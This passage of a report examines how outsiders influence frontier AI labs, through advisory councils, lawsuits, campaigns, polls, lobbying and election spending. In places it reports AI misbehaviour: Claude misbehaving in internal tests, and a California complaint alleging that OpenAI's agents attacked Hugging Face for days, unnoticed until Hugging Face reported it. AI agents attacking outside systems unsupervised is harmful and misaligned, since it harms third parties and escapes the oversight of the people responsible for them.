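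Anthropic has described one experiment that outsiders influenced. In a session with scholars of neuroscience and character, the discussion kept returning to how a mentor can act as an outside conscience for someone under pressure. Researchers then gave Claude a tool for getting a short reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Claude often used it just before taking an important action, and misbehaved much less in several internal tests. Anthropic does not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause. Public evidence does not yet show that outsiders changed the Claude that customers use.

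### Was it ethics-washing?

Critics accuse a company of ethics-washing when it talks about ethics to improve its reputation without changing what it does. That suspicion was natural in March, a month after Anthropic's public break with the Pentagon. Green said some of the guests initially wondered whether the company was looking for political allies.

All four participants who spoke to The Washington Post came away believing Anthropic was sincere. One described senior staff who were visibly affected by the discussions and disagreed about whether they might owe Claude some moral duty. Green told Scientific American that religious thinkers would quickly notice if a company was pretending, and that the backlash would do lasting damage.

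The guests' initial doubts make their accounts more convincing. But anyone who expected a sham may have turned down the invitation, and visitors often leave a friendly meeting with more sympathy for their hosts, as Steve Randy Waldman did after his visit to the Treasury. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubted that it was worth trying to establish whether executives mean what they say, and preferred to judge what companies do and what their business model encourages. By that standard, the dialogues have so far required little from Anthropic except staff time. The charge of ethics-washing remains unproven, because the talks are recent and one has already led to an experiment, but the participants' trust cannot disprove it.

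Other critics asked whom Anthropic had left out when it wrote the constitution. In *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues counted 17 outside commenters in its credits. Public profiles, which they admitted gave only an approximate picture, suggested that almost all were men, all were based in the United States or Europe, and none seemed to be an expert on human rights. The later dialogues have brought in a wider range of religions, but Wimmer and colleagues wanted the next version of the constitution to reflect the people Anthropic had missed, which is harder than inviting them.

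Anthropic asked how religious traditions form good character so that it could apply the lessons to Claude. An essay from the Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, argued that the company did not ask as seriously what Claude's users should remain able to do for themselves. The essay's author had asked Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, whether people think better on their own after using Claude, and Clark said the company had not measured it. A company that chooses the questions can get excellent advice without hearing about the problems that would be hardest for it to fix.

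### Advisory councils

Members of a standing council, unlike survey participants, can later ask what happened to their advice. But the company usually picks the members and is free to ignore them, so most councils fit Arnstein's description of placation.

In March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. The protest led Google to cancel the whole council about a week after announcing it, so the council had little time to advise the company.

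Meta's AI advisory group, formed in 2024, had much better access, but its four members were all technology executives or investors. Two of them, Patrick Collison and Charlie Songhurst, soon joined Meta's board of directors, and a third, Nat Friedman, joined its AI leadership. Meta has also given outsiders some authority through the Oversight Board. It set up this board in 2020 and has promised to obey its rulings on individual Facebook and Instagram posts. In Arnstein's terms this is close to delegated power, although Meta helped to choose the first members. The promise doesn't cover the training or release of AI models, and Meta may reject the Oversight Board's advice on policy. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the Oversight Board later criticised it for acting hastily and outside its normal procedure.

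OpenAI has followed one council's advice in one case and overruled it in another. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (October 2025), OpenAI introduced the council's specialists in psychology, psychiatry and child development, and wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". It had already consulted some of them informally about parental controls for ChatGPT. They helped it decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and their comments changed the tone of those messages. This is OpenAI's own account, but it is specific and describes a plausible kind of influence that demanded little of the company.

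Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent and that children would get around the age checks. One member said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT. OpenAI had already told them it planned to go ahead.

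In March OpenAI first postponed the feature, saying that it wanted to concentrate on other products, and then shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributed the decision to pressure from all three groups. The council's warning came first, and OpenAI gave up a product that Altman had suggested would increase revenue. But there were other good reasons to stop. The system for estimating users' ages had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, and ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week. OpenAI was also closing its video app, Sora, that week. The council had failed to stop the plan on its own in January, but it may have strengthened the position of worried employees and investors, who could hurt the company by leaving or withholding money.

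Many participants in OpenAI's survey, by contrast, had wanted ChatGPT to offer erotica to adults. The company acknowledged that participants had judged the replies without considering children's safety or emotional dependence, the council's main concerns. Because one group of outsiders was in favour and another opposed, OpenAI could have cited public input to support either decision.

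## When has pressure from civil society worked?

Most people who want to change a frontier lab are never invited to advise one. They write open letters, sue, march, cancel subscriptions or turn up at planning meetings. Some of these campaigns have changed a lab's decision within days, while others have gathered tens of thousands of signatures with no visible effect.

Perhaps outsiders win when they can stop or delay something the lab wants. That power may come from the law, from customers' money or from a council's control over land. If this is right, campaigns should do better on products, which courts and customers can easily influence, than on model training, which happens in private and which few laws cover.

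### OpenAI's nonprofit

In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business and have the nonprofit run charitable projects in health care, education and science instead. Opponents could turn to charity law, because the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, acts for the people a charity exists to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in his state.

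In January 2024 the consumer group Public Citizen asked Bonta to examine OpenAI's charitable status, and dozens of California charities and community groups later made similar requests. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers wrote to both attorneys general, warning that the plan threatened OpenAI's founding purpose and would remove the safeguards protecting that purpose (ProMarket, 2025).

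On 5 May, a little over four months after publishing the plan, OpenAI dropped the part that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The company said it had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and after talks with the two attorneys general (OpenAI, 2025). Few claims of outside influence over a lab have better support, because the change followed the pressure, the company gave the pressure as its reason, and it gave up something it had wanted.

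Credit is harder to divide between the campaigners and the officials. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024 after reading about the plan in the news, months before the April letter. In California, Public Citizen's request came first. Bonta said in October 2025 that he had been investigating for a year and a half (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025), so he started within a few months of that request. The campaigners could supply arguments and publicity, but only the officials could take OpenAI to court. The officials could also hurt the company by delaying, because SoftBank could halve its investment if OpenAI missed its end-of-year deadline.

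Negotiations continued until October 2025. The campaign behind the April letter compared the result with what OpenAI had first proposed in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most work as well as people can.)

| | Before the change | OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | Agreement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
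| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit control the business? | Yes | No | It appoints the directors and can block unsafe releases |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No, beyond those powers |
| Can the attorneys general oversee the business? | Yes | No | Yes, through the nonprofit and 20 commitments |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | Roughly 9 to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the value rises tenfold |

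The campaigners called this a substantial improvement on the first plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. They regretted that the duty to put the mission first did not extend to other decisions, such as lobbying. They also worried that the promise of extra shares could reward the nonprofit for favouring speed over caution. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over the same change, and his lawyer thought the attorneys general should have blocked it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

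The state also looked after its own interests. The first commitment in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California. Other commitments are more useful to the public. Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to weaken its own rights. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

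A year later, critics of the deal graded the company's conduct in *OpenAI Report Card*. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. The exceptions were Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second independent director. The campaign had created Christiano's seat, though the critics suspected that his appointment was a public relations move during the uproar over the Hugging Face attack. He is one of the best-qualified people available, but he had also been one of Anthropic's first trustees and an adviser to Open Philanthropy.

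### Actors, studios and Sora 2

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a model that makes videos with sound, on 30 September 2025. Film studios had to opt out to keep their characters from appearing, and clips of *South Park* and *SpongeBob SquarePants* soon filled the app. Talent agencies and studios advised their clients to opt out, and lawyers predicted copyright suits. Three days after the launch, Altman announced that rightsholders would be able to decide how people used their characters, or forbid it. He wrote in the post, which Cartoon Brew reprinted, that the company had discussed the question at length before the launch.

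The complaints very probably changed OpenAI's mind, since it had considered the matter and still launched with the looser rule. OpenAI lost some popular material by changing the rule, but it also had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Hollywood. In December Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to let Sora users make videos with more than 200 Disney characters.

OpenAI already required a person's consent before anyone could copy their face or voice in Sora 2, but its filters failed to enforce this. Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, found that users had generated videos of him and told his union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October the union, Cranston and the leading talent agencies issued a joint statement with OpenAI, which had apologised and promised to strengthen the filters, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. The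 actors therefore influenced how well OpenAI enforced an existing rule.

In the same month, OpenAI agreed to remove fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained (NPR, 2025). The estate had an unusually strong legal position because Georgia's supreme court ruled in 1982 that King's right to control commercial use of his image survived his death. Families of less famous people may have no such right, depending on the state.

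In March 2026, Sora still blocked public figures who had not opted in, according to *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards on likeness & teens* (Mitchell, 2026). OpenAI closed the app the following month, and a promise about one product does not cover the company's later products or those of other companies. SAG-AFTRA has therefore also sought a federal law on digital copies of people. An open letter supporting the law had drawn 16,000 signatures by June, according to *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (Fuster, 2026).

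### Bereaved parents

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. Other families filed similar suits. On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*).

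This was an expensive step, since it affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Character.AI attributed it to news reports and questions from regulators and did not mention the lawsuits, but a company fighting a lawsuit has good reason not to credit the people suing it. Two senators had also introduced a bill the day before to ban such chatbots for minors. The families' suits had produced much of the news coverage and probably much of the official interest, so they deserve some of the credit. Google and Character.AI settled with families in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

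Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The company responded the same day with a blog post promising to do better, according to Belanger (2025), in *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”*. It gave details of parental controls on 2 September and launched them on 29 September, less than five weeks after the suit.

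OpenAI wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that this work had "already been underway". It had informally consulted some of the experts who later joined its well-being council. The suit therefore probably did not give OpenAI the idea, but it very likely affected the date. An internal schedule from July 2025 would settle the question, and the families' lawyers may obtain one if a case goes to trial. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by adding the controls. It kept its teenage users and continued to deny responsibility, blaming Adam's death partly on his misuse of ChatGPT, as Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reported.

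The controls work only if parents link their account to their child's. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a death in April 2026, almost seven months after the controls arrived. According to his parents, Mathias asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died, and nobody warned them. They want OpenAI to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies that it is safe for children, which is far more than any earlier suit has won from the company.

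State governments have since taken up the parents' complaints. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, among them Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, each sued OpenAI. They used the same lawyers, and their complaints had large identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Many of the claims resemble those that Meta had just agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve. With that precedent, a group of states is much harder for a company to outlast in court than one grieving family.

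### Subscribers and neighbours

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users who had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner protested online and threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore it for paying subscribers and said the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. In February 2026 OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT despite a second protest, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

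The two protests are unusually easy to compare because they made nearly the same demand of the same company. The main difference was how much revenue was at risk. The users' success also shows that outside pressure does not always push towards caution, since GPT-4o was the model Adam Raine had used.

Opponents of data centres can block projects more directly, because developers usually need permission from local officials. In September 2025 Google withdrew a plan for a large site in Indianapolis just before the city council was to vote on it. A few weeks later, Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, estimated that such opposition blocked $18 billion worth of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. Not all of these sites would have served AI, and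 a delay may have several causes.

But a company that loses one site can look for another. Microsoft said it still wanted to build in the same part of Wisconsin. In Memphis, residents and the civil rights group NAACP objected to the gas turbines that xAI was running without permits to power its first large data centre. The county issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025, and xAI put the turbines for its next site across the state line in Mississippi. Local opposition has influenced where labs build and what it costs them, but no lab is known to have cancelled a model because of it.

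Jasmine Sun, the journalist who interviews lab researchers, thinks many people fight data centres because they have no other way to influence AI. She told Qureshi that factory workers in the 20th century could negotiate, since most of their plants had unions. Managers who wanted to bring in machines offered workers safer work and higher wages in return. Most office workers have no union to bargain for them. Sun expects public anger to find an outlet, and a few people have already turned to violence. Someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and someone else fired shots at the home of a politician who had supported a data centre. These attacks have had no known effect on any lab's decisions.

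### Campaigns to slow AI down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all labs to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who founded xAI the same year. No lab announced a pause. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only the month before, so its schedule explains the delay better than the letter does.

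Critics thought the letter made the wrong demand. Susannah Shattuck of the software company Credo AI told InformationWeek (*Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement*) that the right response to a small chance of disaster was to develop safety measures as fast as the models, instead of stopping development.

In September 2025 two men went on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and demanded that the company stop its race to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi sat outside Google DeepMind in London and made a much smaller request, that Demis Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading labs did too. Neither got what he asked for during the strike. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to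 one, and he said he thought so. This is close to what Trazzi wanted, but Hassabis had long favoured international cooperation on safety, so the strike may not have influenced his answer.

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public supported it. Signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, but no frontier lab changed its plans in response.

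The most pointed campaign came from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its statement, *MisAnthropic*, ended by charging that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signers called on people to resist what they saw as a reckless bid for power that the company justified by appealing to the common good. At least 80 prominent people had signed by the launch, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Six days later, the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures.

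The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also complained that the company had dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short and had tried to weaken bills in California and New York. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the signatories included both supporters of faster AI progress and people who want to slow it down.

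Some of the signers were industry insiders, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, and Thomas Wolf, who co-founded Hugging Face. Others were academics, such as the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, has been a safety adviser to xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. This does not make the complaints wrong, and the change to Anthropic's safety policy is public record. But his tie to xAI deserves the same weight as Anthropic's ties to its own reviewers.

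The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, urged investors to think twice about buying Anthropic's shares, but the company raised $81 billion. Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced the six-week delay to the company's next model, but no public evidence links the delay to the campaign. Pretraining had been due to start in November, so Anthropic had probably decided to delay it before the statement appeared.

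### When lab leaders repeat outside warnings

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* (2023) reported that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed it. Their signatures are weak evidence that outsiders without a veto can influence the labs, because the three were repeating what they already believed and signing committed their companies to nothing. Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and Amodei had worked on AI safety for years.

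The events of autumn 2026 are a more serious challenge to the idea that campaigns need a veto. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that Amodei called for labs to slow down, Altman agreed, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The 2023 letter had asked for roughly this kind of pause, but it came more than three years later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company and hundreds of lab employees had called for ways to pace AI research. Amodei attributed his change of mind since 2023 to the models' rapid progress and the summer's attacks, though the letter may have made the idea familiar.

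Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, gave the Associated Press a less generous explanation. She said talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as the military's use of AI to kill people. The companies were also preparing to sell shares and wanted to influence their own regulation. If Shoker is right, lab leaders are most willing to adopt outside warnings about distant dangers that their companies can offer to solve.

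### Does a veto explain the results?

| Campaign | Demand | Lever | Lab's response | Time taken | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit | Keep it in control | Charity law | Kept it, with fewer powers | Over 4 months | Strong influence, shared with officials |
| Studios and Sora 2 | Ask before using characters | Copyright law | Promised more control | 3 days | Strong influence |
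| Actors and Sora 2 | Enforce the consent rule | Union, agencies, threat of lawsuits | Apologised and improved filters | 3 weeks | Influence on enforcement |
| The Raine family | Protect teenagers | Lawsuit | Parental controls | 5 weeks | Probable influence on timing |
| GPT-4o users, 2025 | Restore the model | Subscriptions | Restored it for subscribers | 1 day | Strong influence |
| GPT-4o users, 2026 | Keep the model | Very few subscriptions | Retired it | None | No influence |
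| Indianapolis residents | Refuse a data centre | Council vote | Google withdrew | Months | Strong influence on the site only |
| 2023 pause letter | Six-month pause | None | No lab agreed | None | No direct influence |
| Hunger strikes | Stop, or promise to stop if others do | None | Nothing during the strikes | None | No demonstrated influence |
| Superintelligence statement | Ban until safe | None | No change | None | No demonstrated influence |
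| *MisAnthropic* statement | Reject Anthropic | Investors, who did not use it | Share sale went ahead | None | No demonstrated influence |

The campaigns that had a veto they could use did much better. Personal ties seem to have mattered less. The Raines could sue OpenAI without knowing Altman, while the Center for AI Safety had ties across the industry and still failed to stop Anthropic's listing.

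However, the campaigns with a veto also mostly asked for less. Restoring an old model is much easier for a lab than stopping research for six months, so the size of the demand could explain the results as well as the veto does. Two cases help to separate these explanations. Keeping OpenAI's nonprofit in control was a large demand, and it mostly succeeded, because the attorneys general could sue. Trazzi's request for a conditional promise would have required almost nothing of DeepMind, but he had no veto and got no answer. Two cases are weak evidence, and the famous campaigns are not a representative sample. Many residents have objected to data centres and lost, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the suits against OpenAI.

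Campaigners also rarely hold the veto themselves. Parents need a court, residents need a council, and OpenAI's critics needed two attorneys general who were willing to act. A campaign must persuade an official as well as a lab, and the official will have other aims, such as keeping jobs in California.

California is now testing whether the law can also reach how labs train models. Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI, as announced in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and then sued the company on 16 November. The case is about how OpenAI develops and tests models, rather than what ChatGPT tells its users. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about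 two and a half days and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with models.

Bonta argues that this makes OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal category for threats to the safety of a whole community. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it had already strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he wins, a court could set conditions on how a lab trains and tests unreleased models. That would suggest that campaigns to change training failed because they lacked a suitable law, not because outsiders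 can't control training.

### What the public says it wants

Campaigners often claim to speak for most people, and polls on regulation largely support that claim. The table paraphrases the questions in three large American polls.

| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | 5,410 adults | Are you more worried that the government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | Not far enough, 58%; too far, 21% |
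| Gallup, April to May 2025 | 3,128 adults | Should the government keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules? | Keep rules, 80%; go faster, 9% |
| Future of Life Institute, September to October 2025 | 2,000 adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | Not until it is proven safe, or never, 64%; 5% backed fast, unregulated development |

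Pew also surveyed about 1,000 AI experts, and 56% worried that regulation would not go far enough, almost the same share as the public. Gallup's question is the most informative because people had to choose between safety and speed. But it did not mention China, and a question about losing a race to a rival country might have produced a smaller majority. The Future of Life Institute published its own poll alongside its superintelligence statement, so its figures deserve more caution than those from Pew and Gallup.

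All three polls were taken before the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation, so opinion may have shifted since. They also measure what people prefer, not how much they care. In 2025, when pollsters asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, hardly anyone said AI. Politicians can safely ignore what an 80% majority thinks about AI if those people will vote on the cost of living, but they find it much harder to ignore 200 angry residents at a zoning meeting.

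### Reaching employees and politicians

A campaign that fails with a lab may still persuade people who can put pressure on it later. This influence is hard to test because it takes years and many other things happen in the meantime, but some connections are visible. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, filed a court brief against OpenAI's restructuring in December 2024. It had no veto over what labs train, but in July 2026 it helped lab employees, whom the labs cannot easily replace, organise their *Pacing the Frontier* statement.

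Politicians have started to pay more attention too. Sun told Qureshi that policymakers she met in Washington in February 2026 still dismissed AI models as "stochastic parrots", programs that repeat patterns in text without understanding them. When she returned in March, people in the same circles were urgently looking for ideas because voters were worried. The change was too quick to be explained by the open letters of 2023 and 2025. Sun also credited Anthropic's Mythos model with alerting the government to the risks.

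That September, a bipartisan group of attorneys general, including Bonta, urged Congress to regulate large AI models, citing the recent security incidents and warnings from insiders. The day after Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. The Future of Life Institute had asked for such a ban 11 months earlier, with more than 100,000 signatures, but Sanders quoted the people building the technology.

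## How do AI companies lobby, and what have they gained?

Campaigners who want Congress to regulate AI compete for attention with company lobbyists. In *Generative Influence*, a study for Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who reported working on AI in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Most also worked on other subjects, and their clients included hospitals, banks and arms makers. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hirings, and unions, universities and advocacy groups for the rest.

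### How companies make their case

American law requires organisations that lobby the federal government to report every quarter what they spent and which subjects they raised. Anthropic first registered in 2023, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). By early 2026 it had seven in-house lobbyists, and its first-quarter report (Anthropic, 2026) lists previous government jobs for three of them. Anthony Cimino had worked for the House Financial Services Committee. Benjamin Merkel had been President Biden's liaison to the Senate and, before that, an aide to Senator Patty Murray for about 12 years. Justin Maturo had worked at the Defense Department until January 2025 and in a congressman's office until January 2026.

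All three were new to Anthropic's list that quarter, when its dispute with the Pentagon came to a head. The report lists military procurement and the supply-chain label among the subjects they raised. The research on lobbyists whose senators left office found that clients pay well for such connections. In Britain, Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025 on condition that he did not lobby ministers for them. George Osborne, a former chancellor, joined OpenAI that December to work with governments abroad.

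Trade groups let companies share lobbying costs and oppose bills without doing so in their own names. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists working on AI in 2025, more than any single company. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, which lobbied the White House that year. Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator, and Garret Graves, a former congressman, lead a newer group for companies that build and power data centres. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, said at its launch that it did not plan to lobby.

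Companies also answer public consultations. When the White House asked for ideas for its AI strategy in March 2025, OpenAI proposed that labs voluntarily share their models with the federal government in return for relief from state laws. The consultation was open to any citizen, but few others could offer the government early access to a frontier model.

### What the federal reports add up to

Between July and September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each amount was a company record. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same months, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

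The next table covers the first half of the year. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026), which summarised the Financial Times. Each of the other figures is the sum of two quarterly counts by Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce money's role in politics. The Tech Oversight Project reprinted the first count, and the second appeared in Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

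| Company | Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | About $13.1 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | About $9.4 million |
| Microsoft | About $5.6 million |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million |
| Nvidia | About $2.6 million |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million |

Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter, according to its report in the disclosure database, and $1.97 million in the second, according to Issue One, for a total of $3.53 million. Its reports for all of 2025, as collected by LegiList, add up to about $3.1 million.

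Comparisons between companies are rougher, because organisations can legally choose between definitions of lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying law, which covers only the federal government. Nvidia uses one from the tax code, which also counts attempts to influence state legislatures and the general public but leaves out some contacts with federal officials. Alphabet owns other companies that lobby, such as the self-driving taxi firm Waymo, so its total can exceed Google's alone.

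Sources can differ even on the same company's spending. Infobae's running total implies that Nvidia spent about $3.9 million in the first half of the year, well above Issue One's figure. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), put the three companies' third-quarter spending at $7.5 million, although the amounts they reported add up to $5.79 million. POGO may have added fees that outside lobbying firms report separately, though each company's own total should already include them.

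Safety and consumer groups spend much less. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, had reported spending about $450,000 in total by March 2026, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*. Meta spends that much in about a week. Encode, which helped lab employees organise their July statement, had reported $90,000 across three filings, according to Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants more regulation, has spent more than either group, at $2.81 million according to the tracking service Legis1.

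### Lobbying for opposite things

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic has long asked for tighter limits on sales of advanced chips to China, while Nvidia wants to sell them there. Both companies lobbied on export controls, and Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists three bills on chip exports. The reports alone don't show this disagreement. As Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) pointed out, they name the bills a company discussed but not what it wanted done to them.

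Nvidia has won most of what it wanted on chip sales to China. In August 2025 President Trump agreed to let it sell a weaker chip, the H20, there in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December he allowed sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25%. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Nvidia's annual lobbying spending grew about sevenfold between 2024 and 2025, to $4.9 million, though Infobae put the 2025 figure at $6 million. But Trump credited a conversation with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rather than the lobbyists. He told reporters that he had asked for 20% of the H20 revenue and Huang had talked him down to 15%.

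That is good evidence that Huang influenced the terms. He probably also influenced the decision to allow sales, though officials had their own reason, which was to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Anthropic spent nearly as much on lobbying as Nvidia in the summer of 2026, but its position on chips was less successful.

That summer, OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight and cybersecurity tests for frontier models, copyright, and protection from antitrust law for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Antitrust law stops competitors from colluding, so labs might need this protection to agree on a slower pace, but they might also use it to shut out smaller rivals.

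Meta's lobbying fits Steinhauser's description better. Issue One reported that Meta tried to add wording to a children's online safety bill that would have given the industry complete immunity from lawsuits over child safety and privacy. It also said the White House had stepped in to spare Mark Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai from testifying at a Senate hearing in July 2026. Issue One campaigns against this kind of influence and does not describe the communications between the companies and the White House, so its claim about the hearing needs more support than its claim about the bill.

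### Money in the 2026 midterm elections

Election spending doesn't appear in lobbying reports. Most of it goes through super PACs, political funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) describes a much smaller, traditional PAC, which takes voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each Anthropic employee and donates to both parties.

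Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the November 2026 elections. The totals below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published while two races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half of the money |
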